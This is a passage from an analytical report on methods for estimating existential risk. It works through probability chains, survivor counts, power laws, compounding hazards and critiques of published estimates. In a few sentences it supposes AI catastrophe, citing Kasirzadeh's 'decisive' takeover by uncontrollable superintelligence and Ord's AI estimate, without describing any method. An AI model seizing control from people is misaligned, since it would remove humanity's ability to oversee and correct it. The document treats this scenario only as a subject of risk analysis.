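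The review finds that the chance of extinction from natural causes is extremely low and that the chance from human-made causes is much more uncertain. It concludes that nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage are serious enough to justify preventive work, but that it is uncertain how plausible they are as causes of extinction. That uncertainty is mostly about how likely extinction would be if one of these hazards struck.

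### Longer chains

A chain with more steps can show where the doubt lies. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into an origin, a scaling phase and an endgame. Humanity has a defence at each point: it can prevent a catastrophe, respond before the damage becomes global, or be resilient enough for some people to survive and rebuild. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

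*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe at all, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. (Here *p* is the outcome probability, not the hazard probability.) In the terms used so far, *c* is the hazard probability and *g* × *e* is the conditional probability of the outcome.

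Two analysts might agree that 2% of full-scale nuclear wars would cause extinction but disagree about why. One might think that 40% of such wars would cause a global catastrophe, such as a famine, and that 5% of those catastrophes would kill everyone. The other might put the figures at 10% and 20%. They would have to estimate the two steps separately to see that the first analyst expects more catastrophes and the second thinks humanity is less likely to survive one.

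Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the chain to decide where to spend money. Halving any of the three factors halves *p*, so they advise working on the factor that a given budget can halve the most times. If a large asteroid strikes, the damage is almost certain to become global, and little can be done to lower *g*. Money should therefore go to deflecting asteroids and securing food.

They also describe two nuclear wars with different endgames. In one, a false alarm leads a country to launch its missiles, and the nuclear winter that follows makes the Earth unable to support people. In the other, a conventional war turns nuclear and some people survive, but civilisation never recovers. Later, a catastrophe that an advanced society could easily have avoided kills the survivors. Better estimates of soot would improve the estimate of *e* in the first case, but *e* in the second depends mainly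 on whether people can rebuild.

It is safer to estimate such routes separately and add the results. With invented figures:

| Route | *c* | *g* | *e* | Outcome probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War followed by a fatal nuclear winter | 5% | 40% | 0.01% | 0.0002% |
| War followed by permanent collapse and later extinction | 5% | 40% | 3% | 0.06% |

The sum is correct only if the two endgames are mutually exclusive. Nearly all of the risk in this example comes from the second route, so even perfect knowledge of nuclear winter would leave most of the uncertainty in place. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest estimating the probability of extinction by a date such as 2100, but they also say a lost capability might take hundreds or thousands of years to lead to extinction. A forecast that ends in 2100 would therefore miss most of the risk from the second route.

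Analysts who multiply a chain of probabilities often make one of two mistakes. The first is to use a probability for a step that doesn't assume all the earlier steps have happened. A collapse of world trade might have a 5% chance in an ordinary century but a 60% chance after a nuclear war, so an analyst who multiplied by 5% when estimating the effects of a nuclear war would get a result twelve times too low. The second is to estimate one detailed route to an outcome and leave out the others. A route with ten steps, each with a 50% chance, has a total probability of about 0.1%, which can make the outcome seem remote even if it could happen in many other ways.

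A chain can also contain biased inputs. Martin Hellman multiplied the probabilities of four successive events to estimate the chance that a standoff like the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war. According to Beard and colleagues, he openly chose his evidence to avoid appearing "alarmist". Readers can at least see his four probabilities and replace them.

### How few survivors would be enough

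Luisa Rodriguez examined in more detail how likely the collapse of civilisation would be to cause extinction within about a generation. She considered three cases.

| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction, in Rodriguez's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
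| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than survival only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000. As few as 100 to 1,000 people might be enough to repopulate the Earth.

Rodriguez argues that food and other goods left behind by the dead could keep survivors alive for between a year and a decade, which would give them time to learn to farm or fish. People lived without modern technology for hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests that survivors could too. However, the well-equipped members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting techniques of the local Inuit. She answers that one to two billion people probably live by subsistence farming today and already have many of the skills they would need.

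She also calculates how hard it would be for every group of survivors to die out. Suppose 8 million people are left, in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03%

or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people lived in 80 groups of 100,000, and each still had a 99% chance of dying out, extinction would have a 45% chance. Rodriguez doubts that groups so large would be that vulnerable.

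This result depends heavily on the independence assumption, as Rodriguez acknowledges. Suppose there is a 1% chance that conditions become unsurvivable everywhere, for example because a nuclear winter is much longer than anyone expected. The chance of extinction is then at least 1% no matter how many groups there are. That is about 30 times the result for 800 independent groups. Rodriguez finds such uniform conditions very hard to imagine, since some regions would escape the worst damage. Her argument is plausible for nuclear war but less so for a hazard that spreads with people or deliberately seeks them out.

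Her results also cover only part of Ord's outcome. She leaves out permanent dictatorship, a second catastrophe, and centuries of stagnation that end in extinction. Someone can agree with all three of her judgements and still think that a war that killed 90% of people would probably ruin humanity's future.

### Grilo's calculation

Rodriguez doesn't estimate how likely a war is to kill 90% or 99.99% of people. Vasco Grilo, a contractor for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), tried to fill that gap using forecasts from the website Metaculus of the chance that a nuclear war this century would kill at least 10% or at least 95% of humanity. He used Rodriguez's guesses to estimate the chance of extinction at each level of loss, and added his own guesses about damage to infrastructure and the climate.

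| Share of humanity killed | Probability | Chance of extinction in this band | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 10%, including no war | 90.4% | 0.06% | 0.053% |
| 10% to 95% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 0.081% |
| More than 95% | 0.38% | 43% | 0.166% |

The total probability of extinction is about 0.3%. Losses above 95% account for 55% of it, although they have less than a 0.4% chance of occurring. The result therefore depends mostly on the forecast for this rare event and on the 43% chance that extinction follows.

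That 43% looks too high. Grilo assumed that all population losses within a band were equally likely, so 99.8% of the probability in the highest band is for losses smaller than 99.99%. Rodriguez called extinction "fairly unlikely" even if 99.99% of people died and both infrastructure and the climate were damaged. Grilo also drew straight lines between Rodriguez's guesses, which would overstate the risk of extinction if that risk stays low until very few people are left.

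The lowest band includes every future without a nuclear war, but Grilo gave it the same one-in-three chance of major damage to both infrastructure and the climate as the other two bands. As a result, almost a fifth of his total comes from cases in which few people die or no war happens. Leaving out that band and lowering the 43% to 10% would reduce the total from 0.3% to about 0.12%.

In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, Grilo later calculated an annual chance of extinction from nuclear war of 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about six in a trillion. His earlier total works out at about 0.004% a year, more than six million times as high. Both figures are for extinction by nuclear war, so a difference in outcome can't explain the gap.

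A probability as low as six in a trillion is hard to defend, because a small chance of error in the reasoning can outweigh it. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that Grilo's calculation is badly wrong and the true risk is 0.004% a year. That possibility adds about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ to the annual risk, more than six times his estimate. He may still be right that other forecasters have greatly overestimated the risk, but few people could justify so much confidence in any model of an unprecedented war.

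### Lost potential instead of a probability

Another approach is to estimate what share of the value of humanity's future a disaster would destroy on average. David Denkenberger of ALLFED first modelled recovery from collapse, but later switched to estimating lost future value because a war might also make global totalitarianism more likely or lead to worse values in advanced AI. The risk is then the probability of the disaster multiplied by its expected severity, measured as the share of future value lost.

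Aird lists Denkenberger's 2018 estimate of the expected loss from full-scale nuclear war as about 0.29% of humanity's future potential per year. Anders Sandberg adapted the model and got 0.051%. If these rates stayed the same for a century, the expected loss would be about 25% by Denkenberger's estimate and 5% by Sandberg's. Ord's estimate of 0.1% for a century is far lower than both, although he counts only catastrophes that destroy humanity's potential.

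Denkenberger took the annual probability of war from a 2013 study by Barrett and colleagues. To estimate the damage, he sent a survey to 31 researchers and got seven replies, including his own. With so few replies, one person can change the average. If six people expected a war to destroy 5% of the future's value and the seventh expected 75%, the average would be 15%.

Denkenberger's figure for nuclear war is about 5.7 times Sandberg's. Sandberg may have thought war was 5.7 times less likely than Denkenberger did, 5.7 times less damaging, or about 2.4 times less likely and 2.4 times less damaging. Aird gives Sandberg's total but not its factors, so readers can't tell which explanation is correct.

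The two models disagree much more about a smaller disaster, a 10% shortfall in food production. Denkenberger's estimate is a loss of 0.15% a year, about 650 times Sandberg's 0.00023%. An assumption that scales every result equally, such as general optimism about recovery, can't explain why the gap is wider here. The models must also differ on how often food shortfalls happen or how much lasting harm a modest one does. A 10% shortfall need not end civilisation, so the assumed link between temporary hunger and the distant future deserves particular scrutiny.

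An estimate of lost potential can include harms that a threshold would miss, but it combines extinction, worse government and worse values in a single percentage. No later observation could show that a war had destroyed 5% of the future's value rather than 15%.

### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Records of past disasters offer a way to estimate severity without asking anyone how bad the worst case would be. If death tolls follow a power law, the chance that a disaster kills at least *s* people is

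P(*S* ≥ *s*) = (*s*₀ / *s*)^α

where *s*₀ is the smallest death toll the law covers and α is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means that large disasters are less rare compared with small ones. With an exponent of 1, a disaster at least ten times as deadly is ten times less likely. With an exponent of 0.5, it is only about three times less likely.

Suppose a disaster has occurred and killed at least a million people, so *s*₀ is one million. The law has no upper limit, but the number of people does, so the analyst treats any larger result as 8 billion deaths. The chance of reaching this cap is (1 million / 8 billion)^α, or (1/8,000)^α. As with any risk curve, the area underneath gives the expected deaths:

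E[*S*] = *s*₀ + ∫ (*s*₀ / *s*)^α d*s*, from *s* = *s*₀ to 8 billion

This comes to 1 million × (1 + ln 8,000) for an exponent of 1 and 1 million × (2√8,000 − 1) for an exponent of 0.5.

| If a disaster kills at least a million people | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median deaths | 2 million | 4 million |
| Chance of at least 1 billion deaths | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Chance of reaching the cap of 8 billion | 0.0125% | 1.1% |
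| Expected deaths | 10 million | 178 million |

Halving the exponent from 1 to 0.5 only doubles the median death toll, but it makes expected deaths about 18 times as high and the chance of killing everyone about 89 times as high. With an exponent of 0.5, half of all expected deaths come from disasters that kill everyone. If deaths were not capped at the world population, expected deaths would be infinite for both exponents.

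A modest number of past disasters isn't enough to show which exponent is right. The standard error of an estimated exponent is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events. With 20 events and an estimate of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.0. It includes 0.5 and just reaches 1, so the same data would be compatible with both columns of the table.

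In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Millett and Snyder-Beattie used power laws to estimate the risk from biological weapons. Earlier studies had found exponents of about 0.5 for terrorism with chemical and biological weapons and 0.41 for wars. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended both laws to 5 billion deaths, then guessed that 10% of biological disasters on that scale would eventually lead to extinction.

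| | Terrorism | War |
|---|---|---|
| Events per year | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that an event kills more than 5 billion | 0.0014% | 0.01% |
| Share of those events due to biological weapons | 100% | 10% |
| Chance that extinction follows | 10% | 10% |
| Annual probability of extinction | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The last step, a 10% chance that an attack killing more than 5 billion people leads to extinction, is a judgement that doesn't fit the power law very well. With an exponent of 0.5, about 79% of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people would kill more than 8 billion, which means everyone now alive. Taken literally, the law implies a chance of extinction of 79% or more. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had good reason to choose a lower figure, since the last survivors would be the hardest to reach. But this means they based the chance of extinction on their view of the survivors, and used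 the data on past attacks only for the chance of reaching 5 billion deaths.

The estimates also depend on *s*₀, the severity at which the power law begins, which both calculations set at one death. For terrorism, this overstates the risk because most attacks kill nobody. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only one of which caused deaths. If one attack occurs each year but only one in 42 is deadly, the annual probability of extinction falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁸. For war, setting *s*₀ at one death understates the risk, since a conflict that kills one person would not normally count as a war. If the smallest war in the data killed 1,000 people, the chance of a war killing more than 5 billion would be 17 times as high.

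Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their results rough guesses that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. They also warn that past attacks do not reflect what they see as the main future danger, technology that would let many more people build advanced weapons. A power law assumes that the same process produces small and large disasters. Researchers put mailing a few anthrax letters and releasing an engineered virus in the same category, but the two have little else in common.

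Estimates for natural hazards avoid some of these problems because physical processes change less than technology does. Even so, Beard and colleagues report that Riley and Love reached different results for how often a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 should recur. Love concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". The risk modeller Gordon Woo suggests adding near misses to the record, since very rare events tend to be missing from it. That gives analysts more cases, but they still have to judge how bad each near miss would have been.

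## Hazards that combine and societies that differ in vulnerability

Most of the estimates so far treat each hazard separately, as if a war, a pandemic or an eruption would strike a world that was otherwise in good order. An analyst may then multiply probability by severity for each hazard and add up the products to get the total risk. That total can be far too low if disasters do more damage together than apart.

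### Two hazards that are worse together

Suppose that a severe pandemic and a huge volcanic eruption each have an independent 10% chance of occurring this century. Either one alone would have a 0.1% chance of causing civilisation to collapse. If both occurred, the chance would be 20%, because each disaster would use up the food, money and trained people needed to cope with the other.

| What happens this century | Probability | Chance of collapse | Contribution to the risk |
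|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| Only the pandemic | 9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| Only the eruption | 9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| Both | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |

The total risk of collapse is about 0.22%, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the 1% chance that both disasters occur. An analyst who multiplied 10% by 0.1% for each hazard and added the results would report 0.02%, about one eleventh of the total.

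The mistake is in the 0.1%, which is the chance of collapse if the other disaster does not happen. In a tenth of the cases where the pandemic occurs, the eruption occurs too. The true conditional probability of collapse, given the pandemic, is therefore

90% × 0.1% + 10% × 20% = 2.09%

This makes the outcome probability 0.209% for the pandemic and the same for the eruption. Both figures are right, but their sum, 0.418%, is almost twice the real total because each includes the 0.2% from the case where both disasters occur. Subtracting that 0.2% once gives the correct total, 0.218%.

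The hazards may also be related. If the second hazard were a war, and the pandemic made it three times as likely, the chance of both would rise from 1% to 3%, and the total risk of collapse would rise to about 0.62%. In his summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum says that research on the aftermath of disasters is especially important when several disasters could together push the harm over the threshold.

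### How long the damage lasts

If two disasters in the same century were eighty years apart, the second would probably strike a society that had recovered from the first. Baum's 2020 reply to Beard and colleagues therefore treats the speed of a catastrophe as a complication, along with the number of catastrophes that occur at once.

The next table repeats the example with each disaster equally likely to strike at any time in the century. The 20% chance of collapse now applies only if the second disaster strikes before society has recovered from the first. Otherwise, each disaster has its usual 0.1% chance of causing collapse.

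| Time needed to recover | Chance that the disasters overlap, if both occur | Total risk of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 0.024% |
| 10 years | 19% | 0.058% |
| 50 years | 75% | 0.17% |
| 100 years | 100% | 0.22% |

Multiplying probability by severity separately for each of the two hazards gives nearly the right total risk if society recovers within a year, but misses most of the risk if recovery takes fifty years. Estimating recovery time may therefore be more useful than improving the estimate of either hazard's probability.

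Slow catastrophes overlap with others more often than sudden ones do. Climate change will last for many decades, so a large war or pandemic this century would almost certainly happen while the world was warming. People also have time to adapt to a slow catastrophe by moving, breeding new crops and building defences, which reduces the harm from the catastrophe itself. An analyst who gave climate change a low severity for that reason could still underestimate how much it would worsen a sudden disaster.

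### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter first presented as a paper in 2016, argue that the field has concentrated too much on hazards. They borrow a formula from the study of ordinary disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Hazard and vulnerability mean much the same here as before, and exposure is how the two come into contact. A major earthquake endangers a city only if the city is in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions can't withstand the quake.

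For a single city, the formula can be used to calculate an actual number. If an earthquake has a 5% chance of occurring, 2 million people live in the affected area and 3% of them would die, the risk is 5% × 2 million × 3%, or 3,000 expected deaths. This is still probability times severity, with severity split into the number of people exposed and their death rate. Stronger buildings that halved the death rate would halve the risk without making the earthquake any less likely.

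As with the invented war earlier, an outcome probability can change suddenly at the threshold. This earthquake would kill 60,000 people, so with a threshold of 100,000 deaths the outcome probability is zero, but it would be 5% if the city doubled in size. Vulnerability or exposure can therefore grow steadily for years without affecting a threshold estimate, and then increase it sharply.

Liu and colleagues use the formula to look for causes of existential risk, without giving numbers. They sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some are unavoidable, such as the need for food and air. Others come from a choice not to act, such as not building an asteroid defence. Negligence has left electricity grids centralised and farms worldwide dependent on a few staple crops. Governments also maintain some vulnerabilities on purpose. For example, nuclear powers that plan to launch on warning of an attack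 accept a greater danger of accidental war in exchange for stronger deterrence.

The last example shows that the categories are hard to separate. Launching on warning makes a war more likely to start, so in this report's terms it raises the hazard probability, whereas dependence on a few crops raises the severity of a war once it has begun. Liu and colleagues also list misaligned AI as a vulnerability, although most researchers treat it as a hazard. To estimate the risk numerically, an analyst has to decide which term each weakness affects and count it only there.

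Vulnerability hardly matters for a few extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable. It does matter for most others, and reducing it can also help against disasters nobody has predicted. For example, a world with varied crops and local power supplies would cope better with many kinds of shock.

### Systems that several hazards threaten

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024) instead breaks each scenario down by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people did not prevent or contain it. A critical system is one that humanity needs to survive in its current form, such as the climate, the food supply or the body's organs. Failures can spread through natural systems such as the atmosphere, human networks such as air travel, or things that copy themselves, such as viruses and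 computer worms.

In the main example, an asteroid strikes because nobody has the technology to deflect it. Dust spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight long enough to ruin the world's food supply. Ash from a volcanic super-eruption or smoke from a nuclear war could do the same. The causes of the three hazards have almost nothing in common, but the survivors would face the same famine.

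Listing risks by hazard makes it hard to see the value of preparing for that famine. Suppose the chance of a collapse through lost sunlight is 0.3% from nuclear war, 0.1% from eruptions and 0.001% from asteroids. Preventing half of all nuclear wars would reduce the total by 0.15 percentage points. Producing food without sunlight would reduce it by 0.2 points if it halved the chance of collapse from each hazard. But someone who looked only at nuclear war would rate the two programmes equally, since each reduces that risk by 0.15 points.

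Avin and colleagues do not claim that a measure deserves priority just because it helps against several hazards. Its cost, its effectiveness and the probabilities of the hazards also matter. Emergency food would be a poor investment if it worked only in small trials, or if governments refused to share it.

The question about prevention can distinguish cases that have the same answers to the other two questions. One pandemic might begin because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, and another because a laboratory accidentally released a virus. Both viruses could spread by air and attack the same organs, so the pandemics might be equally severe, but better laboratory safety would lower the hazard probability of only the second. Avin and colleagues found it impractical to add every such failure to their table of eight scenarios, because each scenario would divide into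 many more.

### Risk factors

Toby Ord uses the term "risk factor" for something that raises the danger from other hazards. Climate change can be both a hazard and a risk factor. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reports that Ord puts the chance of climate change directly causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000. He thinks it contributes more as a risk factor, between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

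Toby Ord attributes about a tenth of all existential risk to war between great powers. He puts the total at one in six, so such wars account for about 1.7 percentage points, 17 times the 0.1% he gives for nuclear war. Most of the risk from great-power war must therefore come through other hazards. Countries at war, or afraid of it, might develop new biological weapons or deploy advanced AI without enough testing.

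These contributions already belong in the estimates for other hazards. If climate change leads to a war in which someone releases an engineered virus, for example, that catastrophe belongs in the estimate for engineered pandemics. Adding climate change's contribution to the total of one in six would count the catastrophe twice.

Contributions from different risk factors can't be added either. In the example of the pandemic and the eruption, preventing the pandemic would reduce the risk of collapse from 0.218% to 0.01%, a fall of about 95%, and preventing the eruption instead would reduce it by about the same amount. The two contributions add up to about 190% of the risk because most collapses would happen only if both disasters did. An analyst could divide the joint case equally so that the shares add up to 100%, but each share would then understate how much preventing that disaster would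 reduce the risk.

Estimates of the total risk are also too rough to reveal a risk factor's effect. Ord says that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, so his estimate of about 10% for AI could range from about 3% to 30%. If climate change contributed half a percentage point, we couldn't detect it by estimating the total risk with and without climate change and subtracting. It is better to estimate directly how much climate change alters each hazard probability and each conditional probability, with everything else held constant.

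Such a comparison has to be about causes. In a later update to his book, Ord points out that action to cut emissions has lowered the risk from climate change, whereas evidence that temperatures respond less to emissions than people feared has only shown that the risk was lower all along. The same distinction applies to great-power war. Learning that there would be no such war this century would be evidence that governments were wise and cooperative, which is a reason to worry less about pandemics and AI as well. Preventing one particular war would not make governments wiser, so it would reduce the risk by less than that evidence would suggest.

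Some disagreements about climate change may come from mixing its direct and indirect effects. *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum, 2024) describes a dispute between researchers who present climate change as a grave threat to civilisation and researchers who consider its severity relatively mild. Someone estimating the risk that heat and crop losses alone could end civilisation may reasonably give a much lower figure than someone who includes the wars they might help to start.

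### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that the field has ignored decades of progress in risk assessment. Climate scientists and disaster researchers now study how hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures interact, and how one failure sets off others. They also consider "response risk", the danger that a measure against one threat creates another. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance, which might catch someone engineering a virus but could also help a dictator find opponents, or weaken nuclear deterrence by revealing where a rival hides its missiles.

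By contrast, Cremer and Kemp say, most well-known books and papers on existential risk assess whether each hazard on a short list could kill everyone. Alternatives exist but have had little influence. An earlier version of *Democratising Risk* counted 24 citations for Liu and colleagues' paper by May 2021, compared with 1,046 for two of Bostrom's, although Bostrom's had been in print longer.

Their best example is stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the Earth by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. It doesn't appear to threaten a global catastrophe directly. But if a nuclear war or a solar storm stopped the injections for long enough, the Earth would quickly warm by the amount they had prevented, when people were least able to cope. Assessing each hazard separately would put the risk from the injections close to zero and would probably leave this warming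 out of the estimate for war.

Cremer and Kemp also call the field's categories arbitrary. Researchers separate existential risks from other global catastrophes, and direct risks from risk factors, but nobody understands society well enough to say which disasters would permanently change its course. In practice, they argue, a hazard counts as direct if someone can tell a complete-sounding story about how it would kill everyone. This standard favours speculative dangers such as AI over climate change, where evidence rules out many of the stories.

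They are right that sorting hazards in this way is a mistake, but analysts can avoid it by reporting a separate outcome probability for each severity threshold. The charge of favouring speculation is harder to settle, because a lack of evidence about AI does not justify ranking it either above or below climate change.

Cremer and Kemp think it is better to ask how much a process or event would raise the chance of extinction, given the state of the world, than to ask whether it is an existential risk. Answering their question still requires comparing two probabilities of extinction, one with the process or event and one without it. Their proposal therefore changes what analysts should include in their estimates but doesn't remove the need for them.

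### Putting vulnerability into the conditional probability

A defender of the two-term formula can reply that it already has room for vulnerability. The conditional probability of the outcome, P₂, should be an average over the states in which a hazard might find the world:

P₂ = Σ P(*v* | *H*) × P(*S* ≥ *T* | *H*, *v*)

Here *v* is a state of the world, such as one with full food reserves or one with empty reserves, and *H*, *S* and *T* are the hazard, its severity and the threshold, as before. Suppose that the world is resilient 80% of the time and fragile 20% of the time. A nuclear war would cause a collapse with a probability of 2% in the resilient state and 30% in the fragile one. If war were equally likely in both states, P₂ would be

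80% × 2% + 20% × 30% = 7.6%

An analyst who pictured a war breaking out in an ordinary, resilient year would have said 2%.

Even 7.6% is too low if the same problems that make the world fragile also make war more likely. If war is three times as likely in the fragile state, about 43% of wars will begin there, and P₂ rises to 14%. This is why the formula uses P(*v* | *H*), the chance of each state given that the war has begun, rather than the share of time the world spends in it. Ord's 2% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would end humanity's potential can already account for these effects if he had fragile worlds in mind when he chose it.

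The reply is mathematically sound but less convincing as a description of what analysts do, since few published estimates say which state of the world they assume. A full analysis is also hard because ten hazards have 45 possible pairs and 1,024 possible combinations, and there is hardly any evidence about most of them. A reasonable compromise is to estimate P₂ for a resilient world and a fragile one, then examine only the few pairs of hazards that are fairly likely to overlap and clearly worse together.

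### Harm that builds up without a trigger

The formula is harder to apply when no single event is the hazard. Liu and colleagues observe that past civilisations often declined slowly, through many interacting causes, and that a small shock could bring down a society that was already vulnerable. They call these "boring apocalypses" in their title.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an open takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, AI causes a series of smaller, connected disruptions that gradually weaken society until it passes a critical threshold. An analyst can assign a probability and a severity to a takeover, as to a war, but the accumulative case has no obvious starting event whose probability could be estimated.

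Multiplying probability by severity for each hazard separately can miss the risk from hazards that combine. Suppose that AI might cause ten different disruptions this century, each with an independent 30% chance of occurring, and that civilisation can absorb any five but collapses if six or more occur. An analyst who studied each disruption on its own would multiply 30% by a severity of zero every time and report no risk, but the chance of collapse is about 4.7%.

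If the analyst keeps the formula by calling the sixth disruption the hazard and the first five vulnerability, the choice of hazard depends only on the order of events. Preventing any of the other five would have worked just as well, so a government using these labels could spend its whole budget on a disruption no more dangerous than the rest.

Here the analyst can more naturally drop the hazard term and estimate the outcome directly, for example as the chance that world output falls below a tenth of its present level by 2100. The analyst can then ask how that chance would change if a particular disruption were less likely or society recovered from it faster. However, the estimate no longer divides neatly by cause, and it may overlap with figures for other hazards. Even Ord's 10% for AI has this problem. He mainly discusses an AI system that seizes control, but he also mentions people gradually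 handing over power to AI, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* could not determine whether his figure includes that scenario.

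## What goes wrong when only the probability is analysed

In his summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Seth Baum wrote that Beard, Rowe and Fox set the minimum severity of an existential catastrophe at the collapse of civilisation in their review. One of his objections was that most of the studies they reviewed do not estimate the chance of an event that severe. A study may estimate the chance of a nuclear war, for example, but not the chance that such a war would bring down civilisation.

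### Checking Baum's charge

The 2018 working paper by Rowe and Beard ends with an annotated list of 32 estimates from 23 works. The table sorts them by what they measure.

| What the estimate measures | Estimates | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hazard, such as a war, an eruption or a given amount of warming | 15 | 15 |
| Chance of a hazard described as large enough to threaten extinction | 2 | 2 |
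| Chance of extinction or a comparable catastrophe, such as permanent collapse | 12 | 4 |
| Chance of an event that could start a chain leading to permanent collapse | 1 | (counted above) |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if human-level AI is built | 2 | 2 |

Seventeen of the 23 works give only the probability of a hazard, which matches Baum's "most of the studies". If we count estimates instead of works, the majority shrinks to 17 of 32. Nine of the 12 estimates in the third row come from one 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong for the Global Challenges Foundation. Another is Nicholas Stern's 10% chance of extinction this century, which he did not intend as a forecast. He needed a discount rate for his review of the economics of climate change and chose a figure that his readers wouldn't think too low.

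Aird (2020) noted which of the final review's 67 estimates concern outcomes less extreme than an existential catastrophe. Of these estimates, 33 concern only such outcomes, ten come with a second figure for an existential outcome, and Aird was unsure about five. The share that covers only less extreme outcomes is therefore between 49% and 57%. Aird's threshold is also stricter than Baum's, because it excludes a collapse followed by recovery. Baum's "most" may be a slight exaggeration for the final review, but he was right that a large share of the estimates are for something other than existential catastrophe.

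Beard and colleagues had already warned that many of these studies left the severity undetermined. The working paper has similar warnings, such as the one in its introduction to the nuclear estimates that only some nuclear wars would cause a nuclear winter. In their reply to Baum, Beard and colleagues stressed that whether a claim is appropriate depends on the context in which people use it.

In 2018, Rowe and Beard distinguished between two ways of using a probability. It is used "in context" when it directly helps to decide how to spend money on reducing a risk, and "out of context" when it serves another purpose, such as drawing attention to a problem or justifying more research. In 2011, for example, Martin Hellman published an estimate of a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next century. Rowe and Beard interpret this as a low estimate for one possible cause of war, and think he chose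 it because people would agree on it more easily than on his best guess. The figure may have been good for persuading governments to study the problem, but poor for comparing nuclear war with other threats.

This is a reasonable defence of the people who produced the numbers. It is a weaker defence of how others use them, since a figure can lose its context when someone copies it into a list of existential risks. Rowe and Beard themselves warn that estimates made for use out of context are easy to misapply.

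### How the ranking can reverse

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the source of some earlier pandemic figures, shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. It reports guesses by participants in an Oxford survey about eight hazards before 2100. The figures are mainly of historical interest because the survey long predates today's AI systems.

The first three columns of figures are the published medians. The last two are the median for extinction divided by the median for a million or a billion deaths, which gives a rough conditional probability of extinction.

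| Hazard | At least 1 million deaths | At least 1 billion deaths | Extinction | Implied chance of extinction, given 1 million deaths | Implied chance of extinction, given 1 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 4% | 13% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.08% | 1% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 7% | 20% |
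| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 3% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 10% | 50% |

A natural pandemic ranks second of the eight hazards for a million deaths but seventh for extinction, while superintelligent AI moves from seventh to joint first. By these medians, a natural pandemic was six times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but AI was a hundred times as likely to kill everyone.

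Both rankings are useful. A health ministry that wants to prevent millions of deaths should use the first column. Using that column to decide which hazard is most likely to end humanity would be a mistake.

Even the first column does not give the probability of each hazard, because it leaves out wars and pandemics that kill fewer than a million people. Sandberg and Bostrom also did not report how likely participants thought anyone was to build a superintelligent AI, so the table cannot give the chance of extinction if someone did.

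The last two columns are only a rough guide, because combining group medians can mislead, as in the earlier example of three experts. The 100% for AI does not mean that every participant thought an AI that killed a billion people would certainly kill everyone.

Sandberg and Bostrom also excluded blank answers, although some participants may have skipped a question because they thought the probability was zero. If this happened more often for extinction than for a million deaths, the implied conditional probabilities are too high. The rows overlap, since nuclear wars are part of all wars. Some rows count every event of a kind, while others count only the biggest. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

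The reversal between pandemics and AI is probably too large for these problems to explain. For natural pandemics to match AI as a cause of extinction, their median would have to rise a hundredfold relative to AI's. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, reports a large gap in a later survey too. Superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, about 200 times their median of 0.0018% for natural pathogens. The domain experts' median for AI was 3%.

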